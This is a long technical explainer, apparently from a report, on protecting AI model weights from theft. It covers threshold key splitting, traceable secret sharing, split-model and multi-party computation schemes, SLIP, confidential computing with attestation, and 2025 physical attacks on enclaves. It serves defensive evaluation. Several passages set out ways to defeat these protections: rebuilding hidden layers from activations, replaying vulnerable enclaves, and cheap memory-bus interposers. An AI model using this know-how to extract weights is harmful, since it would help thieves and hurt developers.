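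An AI developer could copy most of this by writing the script in advance, letting outsiders check the software, filming the room from several sides (with no camera pointed at a screen that might show a share), and having somebody from outside the company sign the log. These steps make it hard for one insider to swap the software, keep an old device or skip a step without several other people noticing, though they don't make the mathematics stronger. A rehearsal with a test key would also show whether the holders still have their cards and remember their PINs, which could have caught a loss like the IACR's before it mattered.

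But the root key is better suited to splitting than a key to model weights. ICANN needs the root key about four times a year, while a developer may need the weights key every day to start servers. ICANN also uses the root key only to make signatures, which are meant to be public, whereas decryption produces the weights that the company wants to protect. Splitting therefore works especially well for a developer's signing keys, such as the key that approves code to run in a weight enclave. The holders of that key can approve a new version every few weeks, and signing it reveals nothing secret.

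### Tracing a holder who sells a share

A holder can sell one share of a 3-of-5 key without revealing the key, and the classical scheme provides no way to trace the sale to the seller. Dey, Hajra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Public Tracing* that such holders face no accountability. Research on "traceable" secret-sharing, which began in 2021, tries to make them accountable. It mostly considers sellers who pool their shares in a program, called a reconstruction box, that outputs the secret once a buyer supplies the missing shares.

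The mod-17 example shows why tracing is possible. Suppose holders 1 and 2 sell a box containing their shares, and the buyer adds holder 3's share, y. The box computes 3·8 − 3·7 + y. An investigator who poses as a buyer enters 10 for y and then 11, and the answer goes up by 1. The answer would have gone down by 2 if holders 1 and 4 had built the box, and by 8 if holders 2 and 4 had. Each of the six possible pairs produces a different change.

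Research schemes have to handle the possibility that a real box could give wrong answers on purpose, or that an owner could build one to frame an innocent holder. *Traceable Secret Sharing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2024) gives efficient constructions that provably trace leaked shares to the servers that leaked them. But tracing conflicts with verifiable shares, because the investigator's 11 is a made-up share and a box that runs a check like Feldman's will reject it. *TSS-PV* (Luong, Park and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Provenance Paradox" and proposes a scheme meant to provide both tracing and verification.

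One recent proposal, Traceable Contributory Secret Sharing, is for AI models that several organisations serve together. Its holders create the key jointly, without a dealer, which is useful but decades older than this scheme. An auditor who traces a leak can publish a proof that anyone can check. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's promotional summary, says that about 62 queries are enough to identify ten colluding holders from a box that answers correctly only 60% of the time. That claim deserves little weight without the proofs behind it.

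The summary also gives an example that overstates what tracing can do. Three hospitals and a cloud provider share the key to a diagnostic model, a pirate version appears online, and the auditor traces it to the guilty administrators. This works only if the pirates run a box built from shares. An administrator who copied the decrypted model wouldn't need a box, and the pirate service would contain no shares to trace. Tracing also fails if enough holders collude to reach the threshold k, because they can sell the key itself, which is the same whichever k of them restored it. Investigators must also obtain the box, which is plausible when criminals advertise one but not when an intelligence service buys shares for its own use. Tracing might deter a holder who fears losing their career, but independent holders and regular refreshing protect the key better.

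### When the key is in use

The methods described so far protect the weights only while they are in storage. A model can't run while its weights are encrypted in the ordinary way, so a computer eventually has to receive the data key and decrypt them. An HSM can't avoid this step, because it is built to handle small keys and can't run a terabyte-sized model. It decrypts the data key and passes it to the server. Even with threshold cryptography, which keeps the private key in pieces, the weights end up readable in the server's memory.

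Once the key holders decrypt the weights on a server, whoever controls that server can copy them. *Trident*, a proposed system for managing AI models in public clouds, addresses the case in which whoever runs the cloud servers secretly copies a customer's model and sells access to it. The same danger exists in a developer's own data centre, where an administrator controls the server. The key holders can't undo the decryption or see what happens to the weights afterwards.

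A company can reduce the exposure by giving every file its own data key, decrypting archived files only on a machine without a network connection, and wiping that machine before anybody leaves the room. In the earlier inventory of 57 files, a split key used this way can effectively protect the seven in storage, which are a master, two backups and four checkpoints. The other 50 are serving copies that stay decrypted around the clock, so an administrator who can read the memory of any one of the servers holding them can take the weights without asking a key holder.

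## Splitting the weights themselves, in storage and in computation

Splitting a key leaves the encrypted file in one piece. If the person who generated the key secretly kept a copy of it, they need only one stolen backup to get all the weights. A company can prevent this by splitting the file too, so that no single site stores all of it. The 50 serving copies are harder to protect, because splitting would work only if several parties could run a model together without any of them holding all of it.

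### Dispersing a stored file

Split among five sites by Shamir's scheme, a 2 TB file would take up 10 TB. In 1993 the cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk published a method that needs only a third of that. For five sites, any three of which can restore the file, it works like this:

- The company encrypts the file with a random key.
- It disperses the encrypted file into five pieces, any three of which rebuild it.
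- It splits only the key by Shamir's scheme, with a threshold of three.
- Each site receives one piece of the file and one share of the key.

Each piece is a third the size of the file, so the five pieces take about 3.3 TB, and the key shares add almost nothing. Three complete copies at three sites would also survive the loss of any two sites, but they would take 6 TB, and a thief who stole any one of them would have the whole encrypted file.

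The dispersal step comes from a 1989 paper by Michael Rabin. Like Shamir's scheme, it can use a polynomial, but here every coefficient carries data and none is random. Suppose three consecutive numbers in the encrypted file are 4, 9 and 2. The polynomial, again modulo 17, is

f(x) = 4 + 9x + 2x² (mod 17)

The five sites each store one of the polynomial's values at x = 1 to 5, which are 15, 13, 15, 4 and 14. Any three of these values are enough to recover the polynomial and all three numbers, so each site stores one number for every three in the file.

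This saving reduces secrecy. Three numbers from 0 to 16 have 17³ = 4,913 possible combinations, and a single site's value rules out all but 289 of them, so the company has to encrypt the file before dispersing it. An attacker who steals Shamir's shares from two sites learns nothing about the weights, however much computing power they have. With Krawczyk's method, the same theft yields two-thirds of an encrypted file, which the attacker cannot read unless the cipher is broken.

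For model weights, the weaker guarantee is usually good enough, because the company already relies on the same kind of cipher for its backups and for disks in transit. Sharing 2 TB by Shamir's scheme with a threshold of three would also require 4 TB of random numbers. If a computer generated those from a short seed, as computers normally do, the secrecy would again depend on an algorithm that somebody might break. Disk space is a weaker argument for Krawczyk's method, since the 6.7 TB it saves on one file would fit on a single disk. But 40 checkpoints would take up 400 TB with Shamir's scheme and 133 TB with Krawczyk's, and moving that much data between sites takes time.

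Dispersal helps most against a thief who has the key, because a single site holds at most a third of the information in the file. It helps little if one administrator can log in at three sites, or if a central server collects the pieces whenever somebody restores a file. One corrupted piece spoils six of the ten possible sets of three, so the company should keep a fingerprint of each piece somewhere else and check the pieces before combining them.

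Companies already split running models across chips to fit them in memory. A chip with 200 GB of memory can't hold 2 TB of weights, so the serving software spreads them over at least ten chips. This makes the model faster to run but doesn't make it harder to steal, because each slice sits unencrypted in its chip's memory and an administrator who controls the cluster can read all of them. To keep the weights secret, different parties have to control the pieces, and no party should be able to work out the others' pieces from the data they exchange.

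### Dividing the layers among several parties

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The simplest way to share a model is to give different layers to different parties. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, proposed this at the AI laboratory DeepMind, so that every party would have to consent to each use of the model. In their example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest:

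- Alice runs the input through her layer and sends the resulting numbers, called activations, to Bob.
- Bob runs them through his layers and gets the model's answer.
- During training, Bob also calculates how to correct the model, adjusts his layers and sends Alice the information she needs to adjust hers.

This adds almost no computation. If a layer produces 10,000 numbers of two bytes each, Alice sends 20 kB per token, or about 8 Mbit/s at 50 tokens a second. Distance matters more, because a language model has to finish one token before it starts the next. A 35-millisecond round trip between Alice and Bob limits each conversation to about 28 tokens a second, even if their computations take no time.

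Bob doesn't have Alice's layer, but he may be able to rebuild it. Martic and colleagues called this the "model completion problem". They assumed an attacker who has all the training data (or a simulator of the environment the model was trained in) and every weight except the missing ones. They measured the difficulty as a fraction:

hardness = cost of retraining to a given performance ÷ original cost of reaching that performance

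A hardness of 1 means that the other weights give the attacker no advantage over starting from scratch, while a hardness close to 0 means that withholding the layer protects almost nothing.

Martic and colleagues trained two image classifiers (AlexNet and ResNet50) and three types of game-playing agent, then reset part of each network to random values and retrained it. For both classifiers, full recovery took about 40% as much training as the original, and reaching lower levels of performance often took much less. The agents were harder to restore, because resetting a layer also destroyed an agent's ability to gather useful experience from its games. One agent became much easier to restore when the retraining used records of the trained agent's play.

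The number of missing weights hardly affected how difficult a network was to complete. Two versions of AlexNet that differed about tenfold in size were equally hard. A party therefore can't make the split safer just by keeping a bigger layer, and has to choose the right one. In one type of agent, the layers nearest the input were the hardest to replace, but the effect was much weaker in the other networks.

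RAND cited an estimate that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train. If the 40% figure held for such a model, the thief would save about $47 million but still have to spend $31 million, which would stop most criminals but not a state. The 40% figure is an upper limit, since the researchers tried only a handful of retraining methods and warned that faster ones probably exist. None of their experiments involved a language model.

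### Rebuilding missing layers since 2018

Later work mostly suggests that splitting the weights gives weaker protection than it first appeared to. Martic and colleagues found that ResNet50 recovered half or four-fifths of its performance with less training than AlexNet did. ResNet50 is a "residual" network, in which each layer adds to the numbers passing through it instead of replacing them. Today's language models are built this way too, so they probably resemble ResNet50 more than AlexNet in how much training they need to recover.

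Some layers of a language model matter much less than others. In *SLIP*, Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024) skipped runs of one to seven consecutive blocks (groups of layers) in three small language models. Skipping early blocks did severe damage, skipping the last ones did less, and skipping the middle ones did the least. So if two parties split a model and one holds only a few middle blocks, the other already has most of a working model.

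A more serious weakness, which Martic and colleagues left for later study, is that an attacker may have seen the activations. If Bob can submit prompts himself, he knows what goes into Alice's layer and what comes out. For a single matrix that takes in 4,096 numbers, 4,096 independent pairs of input and output are enough to solve for every weight, apart from rounding errors. Each token supplies one pair, so Bob would need about ten pages of text. A complete layer includes steps that simple equations can't undo, but Bob can train a substitute to imitate the whole layer. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) calls this "functionality stealing" and notes that the attacker doesn't need to know the structure of the missing part. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (2025) describes related attacks that combine a substitute with a small set of labelled data. Most of these attacks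 aim at a partner's private data, but they show that a partner's layers are poorly hidden from someone who works with them every day.

The activations also expose what users write. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) recovered about 65% of the tokens in computer code and 63% in Wikipedia text from activations partway through GPT-2, a small, old language model. Scrambling the activations before sending them has not been a reliable defense. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reports severe attacks on schemes that shuffle or split models without encryption, including one attack that recovered the weights.

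### Computing on shares

Secure multi-party computation closes these leaks by secret-sharing every number in the model, so that the parties calculate with shares and never see a weight or an activation. Addition is easy, but multiplication needs help from a dealer. The procedure here follows the usual scheme, which *SecP-Tuning* (2025) and *CryptPEFT* (2025) describe. It differs only in using small numbers and keeping just the last two digits of every result.

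Suppose the model has to combine a weight of 7 with an input of 5. Each number becomes two random-looking shares that add up to it, one for party A and one for party B.

| | Party A | Party B | Sum | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 62 | 45 | 107 | 7 |
| Input | 31 | 74 | 105 | 5 |
| Weight + input | 93 | 19 | 112 | 12 |

To add the weight and the input, each party adds its own two shares, and neither has to send anything. A can't learn anything about the weight from its own share, because B's share could be any number from 0 to 99.

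Multiplying the shares separately would give the wrong answer, because the product also depends on A's share of one number times B's share of the other. The usual solution is a "Beaver triple", named after the cryptographer Donald Beaver. A dealer picks two random numbers, say 20 and 9, and works out their product, 180, which becomes 80. The dealer splits all three into shares. A gets 13, 50 and 33, and B gets 7, 59 and 47. The multiplication then takes three steps:

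- Each party subtracts its share of 20 from its share of the weight and announces the result. A announces 49 and B announces 38, which add up to 87. This is the same as −13, the difference between 7 and 20.
- They do the same with the input and the 9. A announces 81 and B announces 15, which add up to 96, or −4.
- A calculates 33 − 13·50 − 4·13 + 13·4 = −617, which becomes 83. B calculates 47 − 13·59 − 4·7 = −748, which becomes 52.

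The new shares, 83 and 52, add up to 135, so the result is 35, or 7·5. Announcing the 87 revealed nothing about the weight, because the random 20 hid it. The parties must use a new triple for every secret they hide. If they used the same 20 to hide two weights, the difference between the two announced numbers would equal the difference between the weights.

A language model mostly multiplies and adds, so this covers the bulk of its work. Das and colleagues found that the remaining steps take most of the time, although they account for little of the work in ordinary computing. A model often has to find out whether a number is positive or which number in a list is the largest, and a single share reveals neither. The parties therefore have to work through the number almost digit by digit, sending messages back and forth.

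Homomorphic encryption avoids most of the messages between parties. One party calculates on encrypted numbers, without the key, and sends back an encrypted result. Each operation takes much more computing power. Many systems combine homomorphic encryption with secret-sharing.

### How slow it is

No published system is nearly as fast as an ordinary chatbot. *From Models to Services* (2026) credits a system called PUMA with the first test on a model of 7 billion weights. PUMA took about five minutes per token, so a 500-token answer would take about 42 hours. An ordinary server that produces 50 tokens a second is 15,000 times faster.

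Some newer systems use graphics processors to speed up the work. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) used two servers with one graphics processor each. It ran models of up to 8 billion weights, but its main results are for smaller models. The table combines those results with figures that *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) collected from earlier papers.

| System | Task | Time | Traffic |
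|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | One token, 7 billion weights | 5 minutes | not given |
| BumbleBee | One token, 7 billion weights | 8 minutes | not given |
| THOR (homomorphic) | 128 tokens through BERT-base | 10 minutes | not given |
| FuseFSS | 128 tokens through GPT-2 | 1.1 seconds | 0.8 GB |
| FuseFSS | 128 tokens through GPT-Neo | 5.1 seconds | 3.9 GB |

The rows don't form a ranking. Das and colleagues compared 62 systems and found that only one of the 1,891 pairs was directly comparable, because papers differ in their hardware, their security assumptions and the overheads they leave out. They also found that none of the headline speedups came from better cryptography alone.

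FuseFSS shows how large the omitted overhead can be. Before each run, a dealer has to supply single-use material similar to the triples above. GPT-Neo needs 65.7 GB of it per run of 128 tokens, so a day of continuous use would require about 1.1 million GB. The times also depend on distance. Ma and colleagues measured 1.1 seconds for BERT-base but estimated 9.9 seconds over a long-distance network, which independent organisations in different cities would have to use.

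Even these figures are too low for a company that wants to hide its weights. FuseFSS treats the weights as public by default and hides only the user's prompt. Many other systems hide the weights from the user but leave the provider with a complete copy, because researchers in this field mainly want to protect customers from AI companies. A developer worried about its own administrators has to secret-share the weights among separate servers, which makes the multiplications take more work.

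The largest model in any of the 62 systems has 13 billion weights, while the largest production models have more than a trillion. For a model of about 70 billion weights, Das and colleagues project minutes to hours of computing per token, gigabytes of traffic and terabytes of data for the initial setup. Companies can't serve frontier models this way. The method could still suit a small model whose answers are rarely needed and very sensitive, such as one that makes a single decision a day.

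### Keeping part of each matrix on a trusted machine

SLIP, a method by Refael and colleagues at Microsoft, puts most of the model on cheap machines that a thief may control completely and keeps a small, valuable part of some layers on a trusted machine. Microsoft had phones, laptops and cheap servers in mind, but the same division could apply to a data centre with many serving machines and a few well-guarded ones.

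The method relies on singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple matrices in order of strength. For a large matrix W the sum is

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each u is a column of numbers, each vᵀ is a row, and σ is the strength of the term, with the strongest first. Charlie keeps the first k terms and David gets the sum of the rest. With k = 50 and a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, Charlie's terms contain about 410,000 numbers, against 16.8 million in the full matrix. For a very small matrix, the sum looks like this:

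| Full matrix | Charlie's part (strength 8) | David's part (strength 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 5  3 | 4  4 | 1  −1 |
| 3  5 | 4  4 | −1  1 |

To apply the matrix to an input of (2, 1), Charlie first hides the input behind a random mask, because David could otherwise collect inputs and outputs and solve for the hidden part:

- Charlie picks the mask (4, 9) in advance and works out what David's part would do to it, which is (−5, 5).
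- Charlie adds the mask to the input and sends David (6, 10).
- David applies his part and returns (−4, 4).
- Charlie subtracts (−5, 5) and gets (1, −1), the correct result for the unmasked input.
- Charlie's own part gives (12, 12), and the total is (13, 11), exactly what the full matrix gives.

Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime, so the masked numbers are completely random to David. The model loses no accuracy.

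*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) added a check against a David who sends back wrong answers. Charlie picks secret random numbers, say (2, 5), and multiplies them in advance by David's part, which gives (−3, 3). An honest reply of (−4, 4) passes because 2·(−4) + 5·4 and −3·6 + 3·10 both equal 12. A reply of (−4, 5) would fail because the first sum would be 17. With a prime of about 2 billion and 224 layers, one check per layer has at most about a one in ten million chance of missing a false answer.

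### What the SLIP proof assumes

Jain and colleagues prove that, however much computing power David has, he learns nothing from the exchange beyond his own part of the model, the input and the final answer. The proof relies on several assumptions, which are hard to meet for a company trying to protect a frontier model.

The proof assumes that David's part is useless by itself. Jain and colleagues call such a split "safe" if anyone who has David's part and can query the model could copy it nearly as well by queries alone. Refael and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and support it with experiments. Removing fewer than ten terms from one type of layer in a single block ruined a model, raising its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words it chooses between, from about 10 to thousands. They also tried to repair the exposed part of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, with ten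 rounds of further training on a public dataset. Splits that left 92% to 97.5% of the work with David resisted the repair. But a thief with millions of dollars could train for much longer, on much more data.

Algebra gives another reason for doubt, because in a singular value decomposition all the columns u are at right angles to one another, and so are all the rows v. In the small example, David has a term built from (1, −1), so he knows that the hidden term points along (1, 1) and only has to find its strength. Refael and colleagues recognised this and require Charlie to hide more than one term, but the same reasoning works when k = 50. For a square matrix of full size, David can work out which 50 directions the hidden terms use, which leaves 50 × 50 = 2,500 unknown numbers instead of 410,000. The repair test on Phi-2 used a general training method that does not exploit this. Jain and colleagues'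 proof allows any split of a matrix into two parts that add up to it, so Charlie might be able to hide the directions by adding random terms to one part and subtracting them from the other.

The proof also covers a network in which Charlie and David split every layer. Refael and colleagues' less demanding version splits 70 of 224 layers and gives David the others whole. Whenever an unsplit layer follows a split one, Charlie sends David the true activations. David can then record the inputs and outputs of each split section and train a substitute for it, much as Bob can with Alice's layer.

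Finally, the proof assumes that nobody attacks Charlie. But Charlie also needs David's part, to work out what that part does to each mask, so an administrator of the trusted machine can reach both parts of every split matrix. SLIP reduces the number of machines a company has to guard against its own staff, but it doesn't protect against the staff who run the rest. It also doesn't stop anyone from copying a model through its answers, a problem that Refael and colleagues call a long-term research challenge.

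### What SLIP costs

Refael and colleagues calculated, rather than measured, a delay of 222 milliseconds for a simplified version of the language model Llama 2 with 70 split layers and a 32-token input. David's computing accounts for most of the delay, and Charlie performs only 1.5% of the operations.

The calculation seems to greatly underestimate the time needed when the machines are connected over the internet. By its own formula, Charlie and David exchange 4,096 × 32 × 141 ≈ 18.5 million numbers of four bytes each, or 74 MB, though the paper's table of results lists only a tenth as many numbers. At the assumed 25 MB/s, sending 74 MB takes about 3 seconds. Each split layer also needs a round trip, and 70 trips at 35 milliseconds add about 2.5 seconds. The total is then roughly 5.6 seconds, 25 times the published figure. Inside one data centre, both delays nearly disappear because round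 trips take a small fraction of a millisecond and connections carry gigabytes a second.

The masks are the bigger obstacle there. Computing what David's part does to a fresh mask takes as many multiplications as David's work on that layer. With 70 of 224 layers split, Charlie has to do about 31% of the model's multiplications in advance, and the 1.5% figure doesn't include this work. The latency calculation appears to assume that each mask is built from 50 stored ones, which takes much less computation, but the proof requires new random masks every time. If the company splits every layer to satisfy the proof, Charlie does nearly as much work in advance as running the whole model would take.

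Similar designs use a protected area of a processor as the trusted party. *SecureInfer* (2025) measured 8.44 tokens a second for one that shares the work with a graphics processor, about half the speed of the graphics processor alone. That slowdown is tolerable, but secrecy then depends on the processor's maker as well as on the split.

### Which method suits a frontier model

| | Divided layers | Computing on shares | SLIP |
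|---|---|---|---|
| What keeps the weights secret | The cost of rebuilding the missing layers | The parties' refusal to pool their shares | A trusted machine, and a split that nobody has proved safe |
| Slowdown | One network delay per token | Around 10,000-fold | Small in one data centre apart from the masks, seconds over the internet |
| Largest model tested | Image and game networks of 2018 | 13 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
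| Works at frontier scale today | Yes, with weak secrecy | No | Perhaps, after much more testing |

None of these methods is ready to keep a frontier-scale model secret. Computing on shares has the strongest guarantee but is far too slow. Dividing the layers is fast, but it gives each party most of what it needs to rebuild the rest. SLIP might become practical if serious attacks on its splits, with large budgets and large models, failed. Until then, a company has more reason to look at confidential computing, which runs the model in a part of the chip that is meant to be unreadable to the machine's operator. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* cites benchmarks in which confidential computing caused a slowdown of less than 7%.

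All three methods can be defeated by the parties they rely on, but the number who must cooperate differs. With divided layers, all the holders together have the complete model, and all but one have a model with a gap they would have to fill by retraining. With computing on shares, who must cooperate depends on the scheme. In the two-party example, A and B can add their shares to recover the weight. The dealer can also recover it with either party's help, since the dealer knows the 20 and both parties have heard the 87, and 87 + 20 gives 7. A company that appoints an outside firm to run one server but generates all the triples itself can therefore still read everything. Many systems also assume that each party follows the procedure honestly and only tries to learn from what it sees. Protecting against parties who cheat adds overhead. With SLIP, whoever controls Charlie can take the split matrices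 alone.

Like the holders of a split key, the parties need to work for different employers in different locations, and the distance between them slows every exchange of messages.

### Joint control over use

Shared control is useful even when a model's weights are poorly hidden. When several parties each run part of a model, any of them can stop it at any moment by refusing to compute, whereas key holders lose their influence once they have decrypted the weights on a server. If retraining Alice's layer takes Bob 40% of the compute used in a 100-day training run, her refusal delays him by about 40 days on the same computers. That may give a regulator or a partner enough time to go to court, though it would not hold back a thief who has already started.

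Giving each party the power to stop the model also makes the model less reliable. If five parties each hold some of the layers and each is available 99% of the time, the model runs 95% of the time. Threshold schemes for computing on shares can tolerate a missing party, but then no single party has a veto. SLIP gives an effective veto only to Charlie, since the owner can hand David's part to another machine.

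Computing on shares hides the prompts from the parties that process them, so their consent is a weaker safeguard against misuse. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the prompts could complicate monitoring for abuse, and suggest controlling who may use the system, limiting the number of requests, and checking the answers when the system reveals them. With divided layers, Alice can read every prompt and Bob can reconstruct much of it, so both can object to a particular use, but users have less privacy. Even a party that can't read prompts can count how many it has processed. If each holder keeps its own count and stops at an agreed daily limit, no single insider can raise the limit, and copying the model through its answers takes longer.

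## Releasing keys only to verified hardware

The 50 serving copies are exposed because their weights sit decrypted in memory that an administrator can read. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave. It encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks even the operating system from reading it. The developer stores the weights encrypted and releases the key only after an attestation, a signed report from the hardware that identifies the chip and the software running on it.

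### From power-on to readable weights

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a reference design for serving a model this way. Pattern Labs is an AI security company now called Irregular. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe what happens inside the chips of NVIDIA, the main maker of AI processors. Put together, the sequence looks roughly like this:

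- The server starts. Each GPU checks that its firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, carries NVIDIA's signature.
- The host computer starts a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the main processor encrypts with keys that the host never receives. A driver inside it opens an encrypted connection to the GPUs.
- The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software, which changes completely if even one character of the program changes. The enclave generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private.
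- The hardware signs a report containing the fingerprint and the public key. A key service checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint on a list of approved versions.
- If both checks pass, the key service locks the weights key with the enclave's public key and sends it over.
- The enclave unlocks the weights key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the GPUs over the encrypted connection.

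An administrator who controls the network can copy all these messages and still not get the key, because only the enclave has the private key that decrypts the reply. Sending the key service an old report doesn't help, since the service would encrypt its reply with an old public key. A modified program has a different fingerprint, so the key service refuses it.

According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, this check typically happens once, at startup. It therefore adds no delay to later requests, but it also gives the key service no information about the machine after startup.

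### Who is shut out, and who has to be trusted

| Step | What the developer has to trust | What a failure would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The chip makers' designs, firmware and signing keys | Altered firmware could read protected memory |
| Attestation | The secret keys in the chips and the makers' certificates for them | A forged report could pass as genuine |
| Check | The approved list and everyone who can change it | Hostile software could receive the key |
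| Release | The key service and its administrators | Somebody could use the key directly |
| Decryption | The approved program and the people who write, build and sign it | The program could send out the weights |

The scheme is designed to shut out anyone who controls the server only through software, including the cloud operator's administrators and the developer's own. NVIDIA's chips also restrict the remote-management routes that technicians use, so technicians can see little more than the card's health. Administrators can still switch a machine off, and they can see the timing and size of its traffic, as the AI developer Cohere acknowledges in its *Security Model* for an encrypted model service it sells.

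Software attacks have occasionally still succeeded. A timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights through side channels, the indirect traces a computation leaves outside its protected memory. When other researchers released a toolkit for measuring such traces on AMD's processors, AMD said in its *SNPeek* bulletin that these side channels were known and out of scope, but that its newest processors have features that address some of them. AMD does patch other flaws, including one that could have let a malicious host corrupt a protected machine (AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*).

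A patch protects the weights only if the key service also stops accepting the unpatched version. Otherwise an attacker can start an old enclave with a known flaw, let it obtain the key and then break into it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. The approved list must therefore set minimum firmware versions and drop retired programs. It must also exclude any program running in debug mode, because that mode lets an outsider watch the program work.

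### Where the key service runs

The simplest choice is the cloud provider's key service, which often has built-in support for checking attestations. But anyone who can edit its release policy can give themselves access to the keys. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an attacker compromises a developer's Amazon administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, changes one policy and decrypts them without using an enclave.

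Running the key service on the developer's own computers removes the cloud provider from key release, but the developer then has to write and defend difficult software and guard against its own administrators. The key service can instead run inside an enclave, where the key is created and never leaves. RAND effectively requires this for its two highest levels of protection. Such a service is awkward to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage and lose the key when they restart.

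For a particularly dangerous model, the developer can keep the key service offline and connect it only when servers have to start. If starting the key service also requires several holders of a split key, the people who looked after stored copies in the earlier examples can also control when servers load new copies of the model. If servers run for weeks between restarts, these people would be needed every few days at most.

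### Which chips support it

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. One protected H100 works well enough for a small model, but a large model needs several GPUs. In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, the links between GPUs carry unencrypted data because NVIDIA removed the encryption to improve performance. Those links mainly carry activations, but as with divided layers, a thief who records enough activations can train a substitute model.

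The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts the links for up to eight GPUs, but in August 2025 NVIDIA's release notes still listed it for single-GPU use only (NVIDIA, 2025). By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid had measured encrypted traffic among eight B200 chips (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026).

Each B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so eight hold about 1.46 TB. A 1 TB model fits, with room for data from users' conversations, but a 2 TB model needs at least two servers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, and they expect it to be harder to protect efficiently. VentureBeat reported that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system, announced in January 2026, extends the encrypted area to a whole rack with 72 GPUs and 36 main processors. The system has since entered production, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production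 for agentic AI factories*.

### How much slower it is

| Test | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| B200, large model on 4 or 8 GPUs, well configured | 1.5% to 3% |
| B200, standard software or unfavourable workloads | 30% to 40% |
| B200, training on 8 GPUs | 10% to 13% |
| B300, NVIDIA's own test | 1.0% to 7.5% |
| H100, swapping models in and out of memory | 31% to 41% |

Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai produced the B200 figures by running each test twice on the same machine, changing only the protection. Most of the avoidable loss came from the encrypted channel that carries commands to the GPU, which adds at least 12 microseconds per command. In a test program that sent 181 commands per step, each step took 6.36 milliseconds with protection and 2.64 without. Recording all the commands as a single bundle cut these times to 2.59 and 2.50 milliseconds.

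In NVIDIA's table for the B300, the chip averaged about 96% of its unprotected performance across 14 settings, and only two settings reached the 98% in the company's headline. For the H100, *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reported throughput 45% to 70% higher without protection. The server in that study kept swapping models, and each swap had to pass through encryption.

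A frontier developer would rarely reload a model, because a serving copy stays loaded. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB a second into each protected GPU, so loading 1 TB across eight of them would take around 13 seconds if all eight ran at full speed. A company with 50 serving copies would have to buy hardware for two more to make up for a 3% slowdown, or for 27 more to make up for a 35% slowdown. On current chips, cost is a weak reason for leaving the protection off. These tests measured only speed, and Asad and Grunseid assumed the protection was secure.

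### Designs for serving models this way

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design puts only a small loader program in the enclave. The loader fetches a model's encrypted weights and architecture, decrypts them and runs the model. It contains no secrets of its own, so everyone involved can inspect its code, and the same loader can serve many models. It can communicate with the outside only through one narrow channel to the host.

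Anthropic presented this as technology it was researching and building to secure its weights and protect its users' privacy. *OpenPcc* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google and Apple among the companies with enclave-based designs, and describes the assurances of Google's service as difficult to verify. Protecting users and protecting weights from the operator require much the same hardware, but a service built for users' privacy may leave the weights outside the protected part.

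An attestation can cover very little of a live service. Bednar, in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, checked the chain for Venice, an AI service that advertises private use. He verified part of it, but found that the gateway assembled its code at startup instead of running a fixed program with a known fingerprint. An administrator's login key might have been added to the enclave, and nothing in the attestation would show whether it had. The attestation also did not measure the serving software or the weights. Because a valid signature on an incomplete report proves very little, a developer has to check just as closely what its own attestation measures.

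### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that break the protection using cheap equipment and physical access to a server. Intel's versions of the protected area are called SGX and TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

| Attack | Researchers | Products affected | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham | SGX and SEV-SNP on older servers | About $50 |
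| WireTap | Georgia Tech, Purdue | SGX on older servers | Up to $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP on current servers | Under $1,000 |

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) describes how Battering RAM and WireTap exposed data that processors were supposed to keep secret. TEE.fail extended this kind of attack to current servers, including those protected by TDX, and exposed data including secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines. The Hacker News (2025) reported that an attacker with those keys can run AI work on an unprotected machine and still pass NVIDIA's check. The attacker does not have to break the GPU itself, because its protection depends on the main processor next to it.

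The makers mostly answered that their products were never meant to resist this. In its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement, Intel stood by its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, for the same reason. NVIDIA acknowledged the issue, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. In a white paper two months earlier, NVIDIA had promised protection against "basic physical attacks" but not "sophisticated" ones. I find it hard to call an attack sophisticated when the parts cost less than $1,000, although working out how to use them took skilled researchers.

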